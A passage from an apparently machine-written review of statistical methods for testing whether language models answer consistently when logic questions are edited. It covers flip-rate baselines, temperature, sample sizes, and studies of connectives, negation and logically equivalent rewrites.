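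p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

The remainder is zero if the edit leaves the probability unchanged, and positive otherwise. Because it is a square, gains on some questions cannot cancel losses on others when averaging over the test.

If a model always answers a question correctly in its original form and answers an edited version correctly 80% of the time, the pair flips 20% of the time. The original's answers never vary, so subtracting only its baseline leaves all 20 points, as though the edit had reliably changed the answer. But two runs of the edited question differ in correctness 32% of the time, so the average baseline is 16% and the remainder is 4 points, or 0.2 squared. The edit mattered because it made a consistent answer inconsistent, but only repeating the edited question can show that the model did not settle on a different answer.

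The remainder measures how far the flips exceed what random variation would produce. It does not estimate the drop in accuracy, which is 20 points in this case, so researchers should report the two together.

Random variation can also obscure sensitivity to wording. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B by rewarding correct answers to similar questions. Training raised the share of matching answers from 64.8% to 93.7% when they repeated the original questions, but only from 57.3% to 73.3% between original and altered questions. The gap widened from 7.5 to 20.4 points, although the trained model was much more accurate on both versions.

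### Temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among likely words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, so repeating a question should give the same answer. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for a baseline, although many researchers skip the baseline when they do this.

Many current models do not allow the temperature to be set to zero. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 no longer support the temperature setting, and that GPT-6 Astra accepts only the default value of 1. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports, based on DeepSeek's documentation and a test, that the company's reasoning model accepts a request for zero but ignores it.

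Some variation remains even where the setting works. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. The order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change. Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and 1.31% of the scores flipped, while the overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, when models judged other models' answers, setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

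Even when a model's answers are perfectly repeatable, a tiny change in probability can look like a systematic effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.52. At temperature zero it is right every time. If a harmless rewording lowers the probability to 0.48, it is wrong every time. Repeating either prompt never changes the answer, so the measured baseline is zero and the flip looks systematic, although the probability fell by only 0.04. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because doing so rounds every probability up to one or down to zero, which can make scores vary more from question to question.

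A harmless edit is therefore a useful second control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence without touching the gender changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure does not show a gender bias on its own. For a fair comparison, they recommend a control that alters about as much of the text as the edit under study. The difference between the two flip rates also needs its own test, which they do by repeatedly drawing random samples of the questions and recalculating both rates on each.

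### How many questions a test needs

The number of pairs needed depends on the flip rate as well as on the size of the drop. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. Applied to original and altered questions that a model answers once each, it becomes approximately:

pairs needed = 7.85 × flip rate / (accuracy difference)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 threshold.

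| Flip rate | To detect a 3-point drop | To detect a 6-point drop | To detect a 9-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 220 | 100 |
| 18% | 1,570 | 390 | 170 |
| 30% | 2,620 | 650 | 290 |

The 200-pair example was therefore too small. If the true drop is six points and 18% of pairs flip, a test of that size has only about an even chance of detecting the drop. Many tests of altered logic questions are smaller still. Thatikonda and colleagues used 50 label-altering pairs from FOLIO. If 18% of those flipped, there would be nine flips, and at least eight would have to go the same way for the exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. A non-significant result from so few questions is weak evidence of no effect, which is a good reason to publish the confidence interval.

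Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also reduces random variation. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, collecting ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition reduces the randomness in the answers but not the variation due to which questions are in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated these two sources for many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers was usually the larger, so repetition is often worthwhile. McNemar's test does not apply to averaged scores. Researchers can instead calculate the difference for each question, then the mean of these differences and its standard error.

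### Several variants and many tests

One original question can produce several altered versions, such as a contrapositive, a renaming and a changed connective. Five variants of each of 200 questions make 1,000 pairs, but these pairs are not independent, because a model that struggles with one variant of a question will probably struggle with the others. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make the standard error three times too small. Treating the original question and all its variants as one unit corrects the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

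Groups of variants also allow a stricter measure, the share of groups in which the model is consistent across all variants. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly without extended reasoning but was consistent across only 60.3% of the groups. Such figures depend on group size, so scores for groups of different sizes are not comparable. For example, a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all five versions in a group right only 77% of the time.

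Testing many models and many kinds of edit raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by ranking the p-values and applying stricter thresholds. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. The mid-p value of 0.047 from the 200-pair example would fail if it were the smaller of two, because it would need to be below 0.025. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead of the chance of any false alarm.

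Either correction must cover every test the researchers ran, including those they did not find interesting enough to report. *Calculation and rejection diverge* is a good example to follow. It separates the 28 comparisons planned in writing before the main data collection from the exploratory ones, and gives corrected p-values both for the planned comparisons and for all 40.

### Settings to fix and report

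A difference in results between two versions of a question means little if anything besides the edit changed. The instructions, the model version and the reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering) should be the same for both, and a paper should report them, because they can affect the results more than the edit does. On Jiang and Zhai's questions about lines of people, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79.2% of pairs with no reasoning, 96.0% with low effort and 99.4% with high effort, so a result reported without the effort level could refer to any of these settings.

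A provider may not apply the setting a researcher requests. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 uses its default reasoning level when given an outdated reasoning setting, without returning an error message. Researchers should therefore record which settings the provider actually applied.

Paired comparisons also need a rule for answers that a program cannot read or that the model never finishes. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers to 99.9% of the pairs in which it finished both questions. Counting unfinished pairs as disagreements lowers the figure to 75.4%. The first figure describes how well the model reasons when it has enough tokens, and the second how often it gives two usable, matching answers. Unfinished answers can also distort the comparison between versions,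 since altered questions may need longer reasoning. When Qwen3.5-27B finished, its accuracy was almost identical on the two versions, but with unfinished answers counted as wrong, it was 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the altered questions. A token limit can therefore cause much of an apparent failure of logic, which readers can detect only if a paper reports both figures.

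## Changing "and", "or" and "not"

Two studies tested connectives directly. Sanyal and colleagues (2022) generated their own questions and trained models on similar ones before the test. Thatikonda and colleagues (August 2026) edited published questions and gave them to general-purpose models without further training. Both found that models did much worse when an edit changed the correct answer, but it is unclear in both cases whether the connective itself caused the drop.

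### Adding a condition to a rule

A RobustLR question starts from facts, rules and a statement to judge. In one simple example, Charlie is tall, Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, and the statement is "Erin is kind". A program adds a second condition to the rule, supplies or denies that condition among the facts, and sometimes negates the rule's conclusion. With "and", this gives six altered questions:

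| Rule | Facts | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| If Charlie is tall, Erin is kind (original) | Charlie is tall | True |
| If Charlie is tall and round, Erin is kind | Charlie is tall | Unknown |
| If Charlie is tall and round, Erin is kind | Charlie is tall; Charlie is round | True |
| If Charlie is tall and round, Erin is kind | Charlie is tall; Charlie is not round | Unknown |
| If Charlie is tall and round, Erin is not kind | Charlie is tall | Unknown |
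| If Charlie is tall and round, Erin is not kind | Charlie is tall; Charlie is round | False |
| If Charlie is tall and round, Erin is not kind | Charlie is tall; Charlie is not round | Unknown |

As in the question about Ana and Ben, the extra condition changes the label to Unknown, and stating that condition as a fact changes it back to True. If the condition is denied, the label stays Unknown and does not become False, because the rule then does not apply. The versions that end in "Erin is not kind" follow the same pattern, with False in place of True.

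The "or" questions are built similarly. The condition "tall or round" applies to a tall Charlie whether or not Charlie is round, so the label stays True unless Charlie is described as neither. The "not" questions keep a single condition and negate either the rule's conclusion, which makes the label False, or its condition, which makes the label Unknown because "if Charlie is not tall" does not apply to a tall Charlie. A mirrored set starts from questions whose original label is False.

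Sanyal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large and three sizes of T5 on 50,000 generated questions each. T5 is a Google language model whose largest version has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They prepared four training sets: one with only "not", one with "and" and "not", one with "or" and "not", and one with all three. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, three worked examples instead of training it.

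On new questions of the familiar kind, the trained models scored between 0.92 and 1.00. The score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and lowers a model's result both for missing a label and for giving it too often. On the altered questions, models trained with all three connectives did far worse:

| | "And" questions | "Or" questions | "Not" questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (three examples) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
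| RoBERTa-Large | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| T5-3B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| T5-11B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The people were three computer science graduate students, who judged 30 sets of facts and rules of each kind. Training on the relevant connective helped somewhat. RoBERTa-Large scored 0.56 on the "and" questions after training with "and" and "not", but 0.39 after training with "or" and "not". On the "or" questions, it scored 0.53 after training with "and" and "not", and 0.61 after training with "or" and "not".

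### Why the Unknown label matters

Sanyal and colleagues concluded that negation was the hardest connective to learn, followed by "and" and then "or". Another possible explanation for their results is the mix of labels. Counting the original, the label is Unknown for four of the seven "and" questions and two of the four "not" questions, but only two of the seven "or" questions.

A program could look only at the then-part of the rule about Erin, answering True if it is "Erin is kind" and False if it is "Erin is not kind". It would never answer Unknown, and it would ignore the if-part, including "and" and "or". On questions as simple as those in the example, this program would score 0.26 for "and", 0.60 for "or" and 0.33 for "not". Its score would be much higher for "or" than for the other two, even though it ignores that word. T5-Large's scores of 0.37, 0.61 and 0.40 are not far from these.

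The scores for each label fit the same explanation. On the "and" questions, RoBERTa-Large scored 0.89 for True, 0.88 for False and 0.28 for Unknown. On the "not" questions, it scored 0.76, 0.76 and 0.23.

Sanyal and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa-Large without Unknown questions and removed them from the test. Its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.83, and its score on "not" rose from 0.37, its lowest, to 0.90, its highest. RoBERTa-Large could therefore usually handle a "not" that reverses the conclusion. Most of its original failure came from questions in which an unmet condition stops the rule from applying and leaves the conclusion open, and either "and" or "not" can have that effect.

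Removing the Unknown label also removed the questions that tested whether the model read "and" correctly. In the example, the then-part alone gives the right answer to every remaining question, so a model can ignore the added condition. The higher score therefore does not show that the model had learned the connectives.

The training data probably explain much of the problem. When the generator joined two conditions in a rule, either both followed from the facts or neither did. For example, no rule required Charlie to be both tall and round when Charlie was only tall. Replacing every "and" with "or" should therefore not have changed any training label. Conditions also kept the same form in the facts and the rules, so a rule about Charlie not being tall never appeared with the fact that Charlie was tall. A model could score 1.00 on such questions without learning what "and" does, and it could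 not have learned this from more questions of the same kind. RoBERTa-Large's scores did level off as the training set grew.

RobustLR is thus good evidence that a model can score almost perfectly while relying on a shortcut, which is what the test was built to detect. It is weak evidence about which connective is hardest, because the two largest trained models did about equally well on "and" and "not", and all of these models are now outdated.

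### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Thatikonda and colleagues tested seven small open models from 2024 and 2025, none trained specially for the task. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the others were Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The results below come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

In FOLIO and AR-LSAT, they changed "or" to "and", swapped the exclusive and inclusive senses of "or", and deleted "not". In AR-LSAT, they also changed "and" to "or". In Logical Deduction, they swapped "less than" with "greater than" and "equal" with "not equal".

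The first experiment used only label-preserving edits. A program went through each question sentence by sentence and made an edit only if the solver's answer stayed the same, so a question could accumulate several edits. These edits change the meaning of the text. In one puzzle, an edit reversed the order of pears and kiwis without changing the correct option, and Gemma3-27B then worked out the wrong final order. A model that overlooked the edit could still have given the right answer.

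Accuracy barely moved. For Gemma3-27B, the published accuracies and flip rates imply these counts:

| Dataset | Edits | Questions edited | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 1 | 68 | 6 | 5 | +0.9 points |
| FOLIO | 2 | 26 | 4 | 3 | +0.9 points |
| Logical Deduction | 1 | 124 | 8 | 4 | +1.3 points |
| Logical Deduction | 4 | 50 | 2 | 1 | +0.3 points |
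| AR-LSAT | 1 | 98 | 11 | 10 | +0.4 points |
| AR-LSAT | 2 | 56 | 6 | 7 | −0.4 points |

Accuracy was stable partly because answers that went from wrong to right offset those that went from right to wrong. After one edit, 16% of answers to the edited FOLIO questions and 21% of answers to the edited AR-LSAT questions had changed in one of these two ways.

The study's accuracy calculation also hides changes, because it counts a question's original result again if the question can't be edited further. Only 26 of the 117 FOLIO questions could be edited twice, so the other 91 could not contribute to any change. Qwen3-4B's reported accuracy on FOLIO fell by 3.4 points after two edits, from 88.0% to 84.6%. On the 26 edited questions alone, five answers went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, a fall of 15 points, although six changed answers are too few to rule out chance.

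The same dilution affects Thatikonda and colleagues' comparison of accuracy with reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade Qwen3-4B's written reasoning on 24 AR-LSAT questions. After three edits, the share of solutions whose steps followed logically fell from 75% to 58%, and the share whose reasoning supported the final answer fell from 88% to 63%. Correct answers on those questions also fell, from 21 to 18. The researchers contrasted the decline in reasoning with the model's steady overall accuracy, but that figure hardly moved because it included so many unedited questions.

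It is also unclear how many of the flips the edits caused. Thatikonda and colleagues compared the flip rates with a fixed threshold of 5% and did not report how often answers changed when a model was given the same question twice. They ran several of the models at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves some randomness. Run-to-run variation alone could account for all 11 of Gemma3-27B's flips after one FOLIO edit if it occurred at the higher of the two rates that Jiang and Zhai measured for other models.

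Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, flipped on 12% of FOLIO and 11% of AR-LSAT questions after one edit. On Logical Deduction, it flipped on under 1% after one edit and on none after two or three, so neither the edits nor random variation can have had much effect there.

### When the correct answer changes

The second experiment compared single edits that preserved a question's label with single edits that changed it. On FOLIO, Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose by 3.55 points when the label stayed the same and fell by 23.33 points when it changed. The solver found 182 label-preserving edits for 68 questions, but only 69 label-altering edits for 50 questions.

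Thatikonda and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the original answer after an edit had changed the correct one. Gemma3-27B did so for 19 of the 69 such edits (27.54%). They took this as a sign that models may rely on memorized answers.

The figure needs a baseline, because FOLIO has only three labels. If a model answers an altered question wrongly, it must give either the old answer or the one remaining label. Even errors unrelated to the old answer would therefore match it about half the time. The last column of the table shows half of each model's error rate on the altered questions:

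| Model | Accuracy change, same label | Accuracy before and after, new label | Gave the old answer | Half of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | −5.6 points | 54.0% → 26.7% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | +2.4 points | 72.0% → 42.7% | 30.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | +5.9 points | 74.0% → 58.0% | 29.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | +3.6 points | 80.0% → 56.7% | 27.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 points | 54.0% → 32.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% |
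| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 points | 94.0% → 71.3% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 points | 58.0% → 53.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |

The comparison is approximate because the study averages accuracy over questions but averages the rate of old answers over edits. Four of the seven models gave the old answer about as often as an even split of their errors would predict. The other three exceeded that prediction by six to eight percentage points, which for Gemma3-27B is about four answers out of 69. Thatikonda and colleagues tested whether the rate of old answers exceeded 10%, but ordinary errors alone would put every model in the table above that threshold.

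Logical Deduction gives somewhat better evidence of a bias toward the old answer. Gemma3-27B fell from 87.3% to 74.3% on the altered puzzles and gave the old answer for 13.1%, again about half of its errors. Some of these puzzles have at least three wrong options, so if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, fewer than half would match the old answer. But Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored 95.5% before the edits and 95.2% after, and gave the old answer to only 6 of 175 puzzles, so it evidently took the changed premises into account.

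The fall in accuracy on FOLIO is large enough to need an explanation even if few of the errors are due to old answers. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that the altered questions may require harder reasoning. An edit that changes the label can invalidate the original argument, so the model must find a new one or establish that none exists. A bias against answering Unknown, for example, could also contribute to the fall, and this cannot be ruled out because the study does not report accuracy for each label.

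Errors in FOLIO's formulas are another possible cause. An error that did not affect the original question's label can make the altered question's label wrong, so a model that correctly keeps its old answer is marked wrong. Changing the meaning of "or" carries a similar risk, because a model may read the old and new sentences the same way.

Label-altering edits do not always cause larger losses. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025), in *PragWorld*, changed conversations about matters such as who left which fruit where, and then asked yes-or-no questions. Their edits included turning "Jack put apples and oranges in the backyard" into "apples or oranges", negating verbs, and five other kinds of change. The table shows accuracy on the 500 conversations they altered by hand:

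| Model | Edits that change the answer | Edits that keep the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.3% | 79.1% |

On a larger set of problems altered by a program, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when the answer changed, at 82.9% against 87.4%. Neither difference is close to the 23-point fall on FOLIO.

GPT-3.5's accuracy depended far more on whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no" than on whether an edit had changed that answer. On the hand-altered conversations, it was right on 93.7% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 52.7% of those whose answer was "yes". An edit that turned "yes" into "no" would tend to raise its score. This bias also complicates comparisons between connectives. After changes between "and" and "or", GPT-3.5 got 75% of the "yes" questions and all the "no" questions right. After negation, it got 52%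 and 100%. On unaltered conversations, it got 60% and 93%. Negation appears harder, but only on the "yes" questions, and the test was small.

### Memory or an overlooked word

A model may give the old answer because it has memorized the original question, or because it processes the new one without accounting for the edited word. FOLIO has been public since 2022, so memorization is plausible. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the usual test. If a model relies on memory, a small edit that changes the meaning should leave its answer much the same, whereas a paraphrase may cause it to fail. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and still answer the paraphrase correctly.

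The test works less well for connectives. A model that overlooks a "not" will keep its answer after the edit even if it has never seen the question, just as a model that memorized the answer would. Paraphrases help only if they differ enough from the original to disrupt recall and don't make the logic harder to read.

New questions would separate the two explanations better. A researcher could make the same edits to published questions and to newly generated ones of similar difficulty, then compare how often a model gives the answer that was correct before the edit. The model cannot have memorized the new questions, so a higher rate on the published ones would indicate how much memory adds. Thatikonda and colleagues did not make this comparison.

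In a related test in mathematics, *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid a number in each problem, supplied the original answer as a known fact, and asked for the hidden number. The open models they tested sometimes gave the original answer again. The researchers describe this as similar to memorisation, but a model could also have copied the answer from the problem, where it now appears. Connective edits avoid this problem because they don't add the old answer to the question.

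### Negation in the models of 2026

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models released in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They added a negation to short questions, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid would be correct. They measured how often each model's answer changed, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly in the original form.

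GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated an answer that the negation had made wrong. Six open models ranged from 28.9% to 62.6%. Chance affects these figures less than it affects the FOLIO figures, because many wrong answers to the original question are right answers to the negated one. For example, a model that chose a city at random would rarely choose Madrid.

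The six sources of questions also offer some evidence about memory:

| Source | GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer | Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (real facts) | 55.3% | 66.3% |
| RippleEdits (real facts, as sentences to complete) | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| PhantomWiki (relationships in invented families) | 39.1% | 67.0% |
| SynthWorlds (facts about invented worlds) | 31.6% | 34.9% |
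| GQA (questions about pictures) | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| PTR (questions about pictures) | 57.1% | 68.6% |

Yoon and colleagues generated the PhantomWiki families themselves, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its answer more often on these families than on real facts, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about equally often on both. Evidently, a model can repeat an answer without remembering the fact from training. Memory may still contribute, since the open models repeated their answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

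The models do register the negation to some degree. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models had near-perfect accuracy on ordinary prompts and significantly lower accuracy on negated ones, yet their internal calculations responded consistently to the negation. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that negation produced the same kinds of internal change in Gemma3-12B whether the model failed or succeeded, but the changes were weaker when it failed. A model can therefore appear to overlook a connective when it has registered it too weakly to change the answer.

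These results do not carry over directly to logic questions. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a reader might reasonably take it for a slip and answer "Madrid". The study has no human scores, so it does not show how often people would do this. Answering the questions also does not require working out what follows from a set of rules. The main text does not report the reasoning effort for the two commercial models, a setting that made a large difference in Jiang and Zhai's test.

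The wording of a negation matters as well as its presence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly between negation written as a prefix, as in "impossible", and the same negation written as the separate word "not". A single score for negation can therefore depend on the wording used in the test. To compare connectives, researchers need to vary the wording of each one as well as balance the labels.

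There still appear to be no comparable tests of "and" and "or" on the leading models of 2026. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) replaces connectives in the reasoning a model has written rather than in the question, so it is more useful for finding the cause of an error. A direct test would apply RobustLR's edits to newly generated questions, include cases where only one of a rule's two conditions is met, and ask each original and altered question several times.

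## Restating rules in logically equivalent forms

Equivalent rewrites change the wording of a rule but not the gold label. Researchers make them with a few standard laws of logic, which are easiest to compare in symbols. Let T stand for "Ana is tired", H for "Ana is hungry" and C for "Ben cooks". The signs ∨, ∧, ¬ and → mean "or", "and", "not" and "if … then", and ≡ means that two formulas are equivalent.

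| Law | General form | The rule in symbols | The rule in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | (T ∨ H) → C | If Ana is tired or hungry, Ben cooks. |
| Contraposition | p → q ≡ ¬q → ¬p | ¬C → ¬(T ∨ H) | If Ben does not cook, it is not true that Ana is tired or hungry. |
| De Morgan's law, applied to the contrapositive | ¬(p ∨ q) ≡ ¬p ∧ ¬q | ¬C → (¬T ∧ ¬H) | If Ben does not cook, Ana is not tired and not hungry. |
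| Double negation | p ≡ ¬¬p | ¬¬(T ∨ H) → C | If it is not true that Ana is neither tired nor hungry, Ben cooks. |
| Material implication | p → q ≡ ¬p ∨ q | ¬(T ∨ H) ∨ C | Ana is neither tired nor hungry, or Ben cooks. |

De Morgan's other law turns ¬(p ∧ q) into ¬p ∨ ¬q. Both laws require a negated "and" or "or". The original rule has neither, so the table starts from the contrapositive.

Every version in the table is false only when Ana is tired or hungry but Ben does not cook. Material implication, which rewrites "if p then q" as "not p or q", looks the least obvious. "Not p or q" is false only when both of its parts are false, which means p is true and q is false, and that is also the only case in which "if p then q" is false. *LGMT* (2026) uses a longer list of rewrites that also distributes "and" over "or", and RobustLR has its own equivalent rewrites.

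Equivalent rules can require different reasoning. In the original rule, Ana's tiredness satisfies the if-part, so Ben cooks. In the version with "or", her tiredness rules out the first option and leaves the second. With the contrapositive, a reasoner can suppose that Ben does not cook, infer that Ana is not tired, and reject the supposition because she is. A model that fails on a rewritten rule may have relied on familiar wording, or the longer argument may just be harder for it.

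### One law at a time

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* reports a separate score for each law on its benchmark, CRTBench. The questions are short. One says that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The table gives the share of pairs that each model got right in both forms in April 2026, with a change to the passive voice as a harmless control:

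| Model | Contraposition | Double negation | De Morgan | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 72.4% | 84.6% | 100% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 94.5% | 92.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 93.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 96.0% | 100% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.7% |

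Contraposition was a serious problem only for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered accuracy about as much as the passive voice did, so their errors are not evidence of a particular difficulty with logic. The columns are not fully comparable, because the benchmark applies De Morgan's laws to 50 questions and contraposition to 290. Some of those 290 rewrites are also not contrapositives. For example, a question about whether cats are mammals became one about whether someone who denied it would be incorrect.

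High reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 worse on questions about "all" and "some". The share of question groups in which it answered every version correctly fell from 92% to 20%, because it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. The paper counts all 119 as errors and attributes them to excessive caution, but mislabeled questions may explain part of the drop. In standard logic, "all unicorns have horns" is true if there are no unicorns, so it does not follow that some unicorn has a horn. If the benchmark's questions move from "all" to "some" in this way, "cannot be determined" is the correct answer.

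### Rewriting every step of an argument

Liu and colleagues tested longer arguments. They generated questions with the method behind ProverQA, so that each step of the argument uses one if-then rule. A program then rewrote the rules, leaving the facts and the question unchanged, to produce four altered sets, each paired with the originals. For three of the sets, the program applied a single law throughout (material implication, double negation or De Morgan). For the fourth, mixed set, it picked one of these laws at random for each step. It did not use contraposition.

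OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, all from 2025, answered the original and mixed sets. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. The models gave different answers to the two versions of a question in 21.1% to 37.5% of pairs.

Listing the laws in the prompt, with formulas and advice on when to use them, barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 67.7% to 70.4% on the mixed set, and Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues describe an evaluation set of 900 questions. If the hints flipped a fifth of the answers in a set that size, neither change would be significant by McNemar's test.

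Some of the English rewrites are ambiguous. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Aurora studies cinema, and anyone who watches classics or studies cinema can appreciate film history. In the double negation version, the rule covers everyone except those who "fail to either watch classics or study cinema". This is meant to exclude only people who do neither, but it can also be read as excluding anyone who doesn't do both. On that second reading, it no longer follows that Aurora can appreciate film history. The effect is the same as changing "or" to "and" in the question about Ben.

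### Whether the rewrites are simply harder

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise logical equivalence, and that greater difficulty does not explain the flips. Their main evidence is that, between the mixed set and the material implication set, o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of questions and from wrong to right on 10.8%. They argue that if difficulty were responsible, changes from right to wrong would dominate.

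But both of these sets are rewritten. If they are harder than the originals by about the same amount, the flips between them should be nearly symmetrical, whatever caused the original drop. The relevant comparison is with the originals, and those flips cannot have been symmetrical. For the model that lost 20 points, the share of pairs that went from right to wrong must be 20 points larger than the share that went from wrong to right. The two shares add up to at most 37.5%, the highest disagreement that the study found. So at most 8.75% of pairs can have gone from wrong to right, and the losses must outnumber the gains by more than three to one. By the study's own criterion, that imbalance points to difficulty as the cause of the drop.

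The other evidence is that Qwen3-Next-80B gave different answers in 19.2% of pairs between the mixed and material implication sets, far above the 2.6% baseline from repeating the original questions. But the rewritten questions may produce less stable answers than the originals. Suppose the model chose between two answers at random, with equal probability, on 38% of the rewritten questions and always answered the rest the same way. Two runs of the same rewritten set would then disagree on about 19% of questions. Repeating the rewritten questions would show whether this happened.

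A harmless paraphrase would be a stricter control than repetition. Yang and colleagues found that some edits to their medical questions changed the results by more than repeated runs varied, but by no more than a paraphrase did.

It is also unclear what "failing to recognise equivalence" would mean in this test, because the model sees only one version of a rule at a time. It has to reason correctly from that version, but never has to notice that two rules are equivalent. A rewritten rule is harder to reason from if it takes more steps to use or more care to read. The results do show that these models could not yet handle unfamiliar forms as well as familiar ones, which is a real weakness.

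### A diagram that is the same for every version

Liu and colleagues' remedy, LoGIST, gives the model a second input that does not depend on wording. A program converts the premises into a decision diagram, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no checks on simple statements. Each path through the chart ends in TRUE if all the premises hold in that situation and in FALSE if they do not. For the question about Ana and Ben, the diagram has two checks:

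1. Ben cooks. If not, the result is FALSE. If so, go to the next check.
2. Ana is tired. If so, the result is TRUE. If not, it is FALSE.

Ana's hunger doesn't appear in the diagram because it makes no difference once the premises include her tiredness. As long as the checks stay in the same order, the diagram depends only on which situations make the premises true, so replacing the rule with its contrapositive or any other equivalent gives the same diagram.

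A small neural network turns the diagram into a list of numbers, which the language model can use while it reads the question. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small models from 2024, on 1,500 questions with ordinary if-then rules, and then tested them on the rewritten forms. They used three training methods. One imitates worked solutions, and the other two, PPO and GRPO, are kinds of reinforcement learning that reward correct final answers. These are the results for Llama on the mixed set:

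| Training method | Disagreement, without and with LoGIST | Accuracy, without and with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 19.0% → 15.8% | 63.5% → 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% → 13.9% | 61.8% → 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% → 16.6% | 62.7% → 66.8% |

Disagreement fell much more than accuracy rose. After GRPO training with LoGIST, Llama gave the same answer to both versions in 83.4% of pairs, but it was right on both in at most 66.8%. It therefore gave the same wrong answer twice in at least 16.6% of pairs. The method itself also produces some of the extra agreement, because both versions of a question now come with an identical second input.

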